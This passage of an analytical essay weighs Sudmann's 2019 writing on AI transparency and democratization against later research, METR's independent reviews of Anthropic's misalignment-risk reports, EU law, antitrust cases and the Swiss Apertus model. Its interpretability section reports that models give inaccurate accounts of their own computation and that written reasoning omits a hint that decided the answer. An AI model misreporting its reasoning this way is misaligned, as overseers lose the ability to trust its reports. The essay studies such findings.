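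He then overreaches by arguing that it is misleading to speak of explainable AI, because deep learning supplies only correlations, whereas law and regulation require causal explanations. This confuses the causes of a film's quality with the causes of the score a network gives it. Researchers can discover what caused the score even if the network has learned nothing about what makes a film good. LIME, for example, tests for cause and effect by deleting words and measuring how the score changes. For a rejected borrower, it may be enough to learn that the postcode made the difference, because that could already be grounds for a complaint, but a regulator who wants to know how the model will treat the next million applicants needs much more.

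### What researchers could see by 2025

LIME is now an older method, and researchers have since learned to trace some of the steps inside a large language model and to test their account by changing those steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a pattern of activity that represented Texas and led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model picked a possible rhyme before it began the second line of a rhyming couplet.

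This is much closer to the explanation that Sudmann thought was missing, because it identifies an intermediate step and shows what happens when that step changes. But the team's method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each account covered a small part of what the model did. A model's own explanation can't supply the rest. When the researchers asked the model how it had added two numbers, its answer described carrying the one, as taught in school, but it had actually combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

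Sudmann's remarks about what the networks lack became outdated sooner. In 2019 he wrote that deep learning still needed to understand reasoning, planning and causal relationships, and speculated that a machine able to explain itself might need some kind of self-consciousness. By 2026 models were proving theorems, planning and completing long programming projects, and doing part of the research that produces their successors. Sudmann had warned in the same chapter that readers should be careful with sceptical views about what AI could do, and the warning applied to his own views too. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can read it, but tests by Anthropic in 2025 showed that this text often omits a hint that had decided the answer.

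### Who should have the button?

In 2016 the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to OpenAI's early plans for transparency, arguing that nobody would want to give everyone a button that could do bad things to the world. A year later, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he distinguished between openness about source code, safety methods and goals. He also worried that sharing research would make the AI race closer, because a leader with rivals close behind would risk losing its lead if it stopped to make its system safe.

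Sudmann treats Bostrom differently in two texts in the same book. In the introduction, he reports the distinction with apparent approval and writes that developers should "naturally" not disclose technologies that could cause considerable damage. In the chapter, he finds the argument about the button "a little bit odd". He replies that nuclear weapons show how hard it is to keep such a button to oneself, and that total secrecy is not the only alternative to total openness. He also mentions experiments in which researchers copied machine-learning models almost perfectly just by sending them queries. Yet he ends by returning to Bostrom's question of how anyone could make sure that an open AI is not used for harm.

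Sudmann's nuclear comparison is weaker than it seems. The secret of the bomb did leak, but only a handful of states have built one, and a long delay is worth having even if a secret eventually gets out. The copying experiments date from 2016 and used small models. He argues more convincingly that the choice is not between disclosing everything and disclosing nothing.

Moonshot's filtering of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro tested both positions. It supports Sudmann's, since the company shared a model while trying to hold back one dangerous ability. But The Next Web reported in October 2026 that filtering lowered the model's hacking score by only 9.5 points, to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor. On these figures, filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement, and everyone who downloads the new model gets one far better at hacking than the last.

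Bostrom's objection therefore still applies. Moonshot cannot recall the weights if criminals start to use them, and a skilled user can train some of the missing knowledge back in. Filtering does make this retraining harder. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the training data of small models, which then resisted 10,000 steps of training meant to restore that knowledge. Filtering also disadvantages honest users, because people who defend computer systems need to know how attacks work.

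### Inspection by invitation

If some knowledge is too dangerous to publish, a company could show it to outside inspectors instead. Anthropic did this in 2026 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. In his chapter, Sudmann calls for something between secrecy and full disclosure but does not describe it. The arrangement with METR is one example, though Sudmann does not make this comparison himself.

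In October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had seen only the company's internal version of that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or black out any part of it, but did neither.

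The terms improved that month, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything itself, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could no longer veto their conclusions.

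In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again found the risk of catastrophe low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers had to take much of this on trust, so commercial secrecy, the first kind of opacity on Burrell's list, remained even after an unusually thorough inspection.

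Cotra (2026) had warned in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, against relying on such private judgements. She argued that the science of these risks is so young that auditors have no settled methods to apply, and that nobody can develop them without seeing the evidence. Her argument is a good reason to publish more, though some details could still help attackers.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority METR has over it. The first two points are reasons to read METR's favourable findings with some caution, but they fit poorly with how critical its October review was. The third is harder to answer, and the new terms did not change it. METR can tell the public that a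 company's safety case is inadequate, but it cannot force the company to hand over a document or delay a model.

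## Universities, public funding and law as counterweights

METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, so a firmer check on AI companies would have to come from institutions with their own money or authority. Universities are an obvious candidate, but Sudmann observes in his 2019 introduction that they lose researchers to companies that offer better pay, more data and bigger computers. He wants public and private funders of AI to support critical research as well.

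### Why researchers leave

The 2019 volume ends with Sudmann's interview with Alexander Waibel, a computer scientist at Karlsruhe and Carnegie Mellon who later joined his research project. The opinions in it are almost all Waibel's. He said that many of the best scientists in his German laboratory were offered salaries about seven times what a university could afford, or more.

Waibel's own career shows why computers matter as much as pay. As a young researcher he went to Japan, where he could use some of the most powerful supercomputers of the time, and built a neural network that recognised speech better than any rival method. But he could not make it large enough for practical use. Others tried such networks again in about 2008, with far more data and compute, and the networks worked about 30 per cent better than the alternatives.

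In 2013 Facebook bought Waibel's company, which made a speech translator for phones, and he led a translation team there for two years. He went back to the university because Facebook cared more about translating posts than about helping people talk to each other. His experience supports Sudmann's concern better than the salary figures do, because he had gained data and computers at Facebook but could no longer choose what to work on.

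In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the wider trend. In North America, about 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. The change in who builds the models is more worrying, because universities have always trained people for industry, but they used to be able to build the leading systems too.

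Companies have long funded science, but Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Funding a revolution* notes that undue corporate influence used to affect only a few fields, while private money has paid for most of the recent growth in AI research. Public money doesn't automatically offset this influence, because computing hardware is of little use without staff to run it. According to *Digitale Souveränität im KI-Zeitalter* (2025), from Hochschulforum Digitalisierung, a German forum on digital higher education, universities lack the staff to build and run their own AI infrastructure, and fixed-term project funding stops them from building up lasting expertise.

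Sudmann's demand for critical research is easier to meet because such research costs little. The Volkswagen Foundation has paid for his own project on AI in science, HiAICS. But critics still need access to what they study, and this brings them close to the companies. HiAICS's *Latest Activities* (2026) records that the project held a workshop in the Berlin offices of Oracle, a large cloud company, in 2024, and that Sudmann spoke there in July 2026 on how to criticise AI meaningfully. In the abstract, he asked whether deepfakes, surveillance, job losses and other dangers each need a separate critique, or whether critics should concentrate on the social context that connects them. Meeting in Oracle's offices is not evidence of influence, but anyone applying Sudmann's own media-political method would have to ask whether there was any.

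### Three or four companies

Waibel was more willing than Sudmann to defend the democratization of AI, at least as a way of spreading the technology among more players. He asked whether anyone would want a world in which all data and AI belonged to "only three or four companies", and called antitrust efforts important for that reason. But he also warned that openness allows abuse, because anyone who can publish to the whole world can also manipulate it.

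Waibel, who had worked at one of the companies, thought they talked of democratization for commercial reasons. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers, and AI services give customers another reason to rent them. This fits Sudmann's account of what the firms gain. Waibel did not think the motive made the companies dishonest, and he said that Facebook had tried harder to handle data responsibly than its scandals suggested.

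Waibel worried mainly about Europe, which had no large internet company and depended on American AI to manage its information. This worked only as long as relations with the United States stayed friendly. He proposed bold public projects like those of DARPA, the American defence research agency, along with more capital for start-ups and faster takeovers. His call for faster takeovers conflicts with his support for antitrust. Quick takeovers bring inventions to market, but they also let large companies absorb future rivals, and Waibel had sold his own company to Facebook. Stricter merger control would help keep a few companies from controlling AI, but it would make it harder for researchers like him to sell their companies.

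### What Sudmann's interview partners told him

The political theme returns in Sudmann's interviews for his research project, mostly in the interviewees' answers. In HiAICS's *Generative Systems and the Politics of Knowledge* (2026), recorded in January 2025, the Zurich cultural theorist Felix Stalder said that AI can create new dependencies on commercial infrastructure that affect what researchers can do. He described the industry as concentrating wealth, and with it power, in very few hands.

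When Sudmann asked about AI ethics, Stalder doubted that "sprinkling ethical dust on top" would restrain the AI industry. His example was robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can ask automated programs not to copy its pages. Search engines generally respected these requests, but the programs that now collect training data often ignore them and may fetch the same page thousands of times. The voluntary rule worked while companies lost little by following it, and broke down once the data became valuable. This is a good reason to look to law instead, though it doesn't show that ethics never works.

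Dependence can start with an ordinary task. In HiAICS's *Gruppendiskussion Zürich* (2026), a discussion recorded in July 2025, the literary scholar Elias Zimmermann described using AI models to read the handwriting in a collection of letters. Such models do one narrow job, and a university can usually run them on its own machines. The film scholar Malte Hagener told Sudmann, in an interview also published by HiAICS, that his team had uploaded scanned catalogues of Super 8 films to ChatGPT and received usable tables, with some mistakes. Two or three years earlier, student assistants would have done the work. Using ChatGPT this way doesn't require a long contract, but a department that stops paying assistants for such work may find it hard to go back.

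Bernhard Dotzler, Sudmann's co-editor on the AI Critique series, said in 2024 that all current AI rests on the large platforms and therefore supports them. His example was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Earlier projects had spread this work across volunteers' home computers, until the company's AI did it faster and more precisely. But AlphaFold also counts against the bleakest reading of his claim, since DeepMind released the second version's code and predictions for free, and Dotzler called the system useful.

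In HiAICS's *Interview with Roland Meyer* (2025), the image scholar wanted closer contact with developers but warned that researchers could become a "training partner" for the technology, merely applying and commenting on what others build.

Sudmann says very little in these conversations about commercial models in research. He asks Meyer whether critics should study AI's infrastructure and asks Stalder about ethics, but does not say who should own the models that scientists use. His practice reveals more, because his group has run a series of experiments with commercial models such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The models debated topics like the future of climate science, with a person copying each reply to the next model. Once a company withdraws one of these models, nobody can repeat the experiment with it unless the weights are public.

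### Proposals for public control

Sudmann left the form of public control open, but some contributors to his volume were more specific. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can know enough to run an economy, because knowledge about prices and needs is scattered among millions of people. Pasquale observes that companies with enough data have begun to act like such planners. He looks for a test of when to break up large firms and when to accept their size but supervise them. Roughly, regulators should let firms grow large where pooled data makes a service better for the public, and stop them where size mainly gives them power over customers and suppliers.

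The same company can meet both conditions. A translation service improves with more data, and its owner can use its position to squeeze competitors. A regulator can't tell how much of the company's success comes from each without information that the company holds, so Hayek's problem also applies to the regulator.

Christian Djeffal, a law professor in Munich, separates the technical, social and governance layers of AI. If a welfare office uses software to decide who receives a benefit, the technical layer includes whether the software records the reasons for a decision. The social layer includes whether an overworked official ever overrules the software, and the governance layer covers who may buy it and who hears complaints. The distinction is useful because a good program can still produce bad decisions in a badly run office. But identifying the layer where a problem lies does not give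 anyone the power to fix it. If the supplier refuses to change its software, the office needs a contract or a law that obliges the supplier to do so.

Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths, University of London, distrusts both companies and governments. He would give power to workplace and community bodies, where the people affected by an AI system could judge it and, if necessary, reject it. For instance, nurses might refuse a program that sets their shifts. They know things about the ward that neither the supplier nor a ministry knows, which answers part of Hayek's problem. But a hospital council has no authority over a cloud company that serves thousands of hospitals, and its members would need time and technical advice. Himmelreich's complaint about duplicated institutions also applies, although works councils in countries such as Germany already have legal rights over some workplace technology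 and could take on the task.

### What the law can do

In 2019 Sudmann found it hard to think of any institution or law that protects people against the dangers of AI. That was too pessimistic even then, given European data protection law. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority used this law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks and restored it after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data. The order was outside control in Sudmann's sense, though only over one aspect of the product.

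The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, goes much further. It bans certain uses, including scoring citizens by their social behaviour and indiscriminately collecting face pictures from the internet for recognition databases. Makers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. For the most powerful models, they must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

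Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties on model makers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission must be willing to use these powers, and European lawmakers have already postponed other rules. Strict rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but in May negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027.

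The AI Act regulates what companies do with AI but doesn't limit their size, which is a matter for competition law. Sudmann thought Facebook had a near-monopoly of social media after buying Instagram and WhatsApp, but doubted, correctly so far, that anyone would break it up. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to make the company, now called Meta, sell both apps. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the commission, partly because TikTok and YouTube had become strong competitors.

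The American case against Google achieved more. In August 2024 another federal judge found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search, chiefly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make Google the default search engine. A year later he refused to force the sale of its Chrome browser, but ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive deals, including for its AI assistant Gemini. The ruling thus limited how an AI company may use its data and market position, as Waibel had hoped. But the government had sued in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the market had changed by the time the judge ordered the first remedies, almost five years after the lawsuit began.

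### A public model

Instead of restraining companies, governments can pay for an alternative. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public computer. They published the weights along with the training code and the methods for assembling the data. The largest version has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetical operations per weight and token, so the total was about

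6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is below 10²⁵, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model could pose serious risks to society. Meta used about six times as much computation as the Swiss team to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The Swiss team trained on up to 4,096 chips, while Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 in one data centre in Memphis by 2025. Apertus cannot compete with the leading commercial models, and no university budget would be large enough to close that gap.

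The model is still useful to a university. The large version takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so two modern data-centre chips can run it, while Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least ten. Its makers also respected the robots.txt requests that Stalder saw companies ignoring, and removed pages whose owners had objected only after the text was collected. However, the public influenced these decisions only indirectly, because the researchers made them. Switzerland also still depended on an American supplier, Nvidia, for the chips.

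### When the state has the power

A government that owned the computers and licensed the models could abuse them just as a company could, and it would also have police and prisons. Sudmann's worry about undemocratic states supports this objection. In his interview with Waibel, Sudmann said it matters whether a tech monopoly is American or Chinese. Waibel agreed, saying that Chinese companies have very strong ties to the government, while in the United States the public watches the companies and scandals cost them money. He feared that AI was helping China build an automated surveillance state.

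The EU's AI Act bans social scoring by public authorities as well as companies, but it does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. This gap means a government could restrain companies strictly and leave its own intelligence services almost unrestrained under the same law.

The objection is strongest against concentrating every power in one public body. A single state provider for all universities, for example, would be cheap to run, but one ministry's budget cut or choice of filter would affect every department in the country. Courts that can overrule regulators reduce this danger, as do universities that choose their own models. Publishing a model's weights also limits the state, since the Swiss government cannot recall Apertus, but it lets police in any country download the model.
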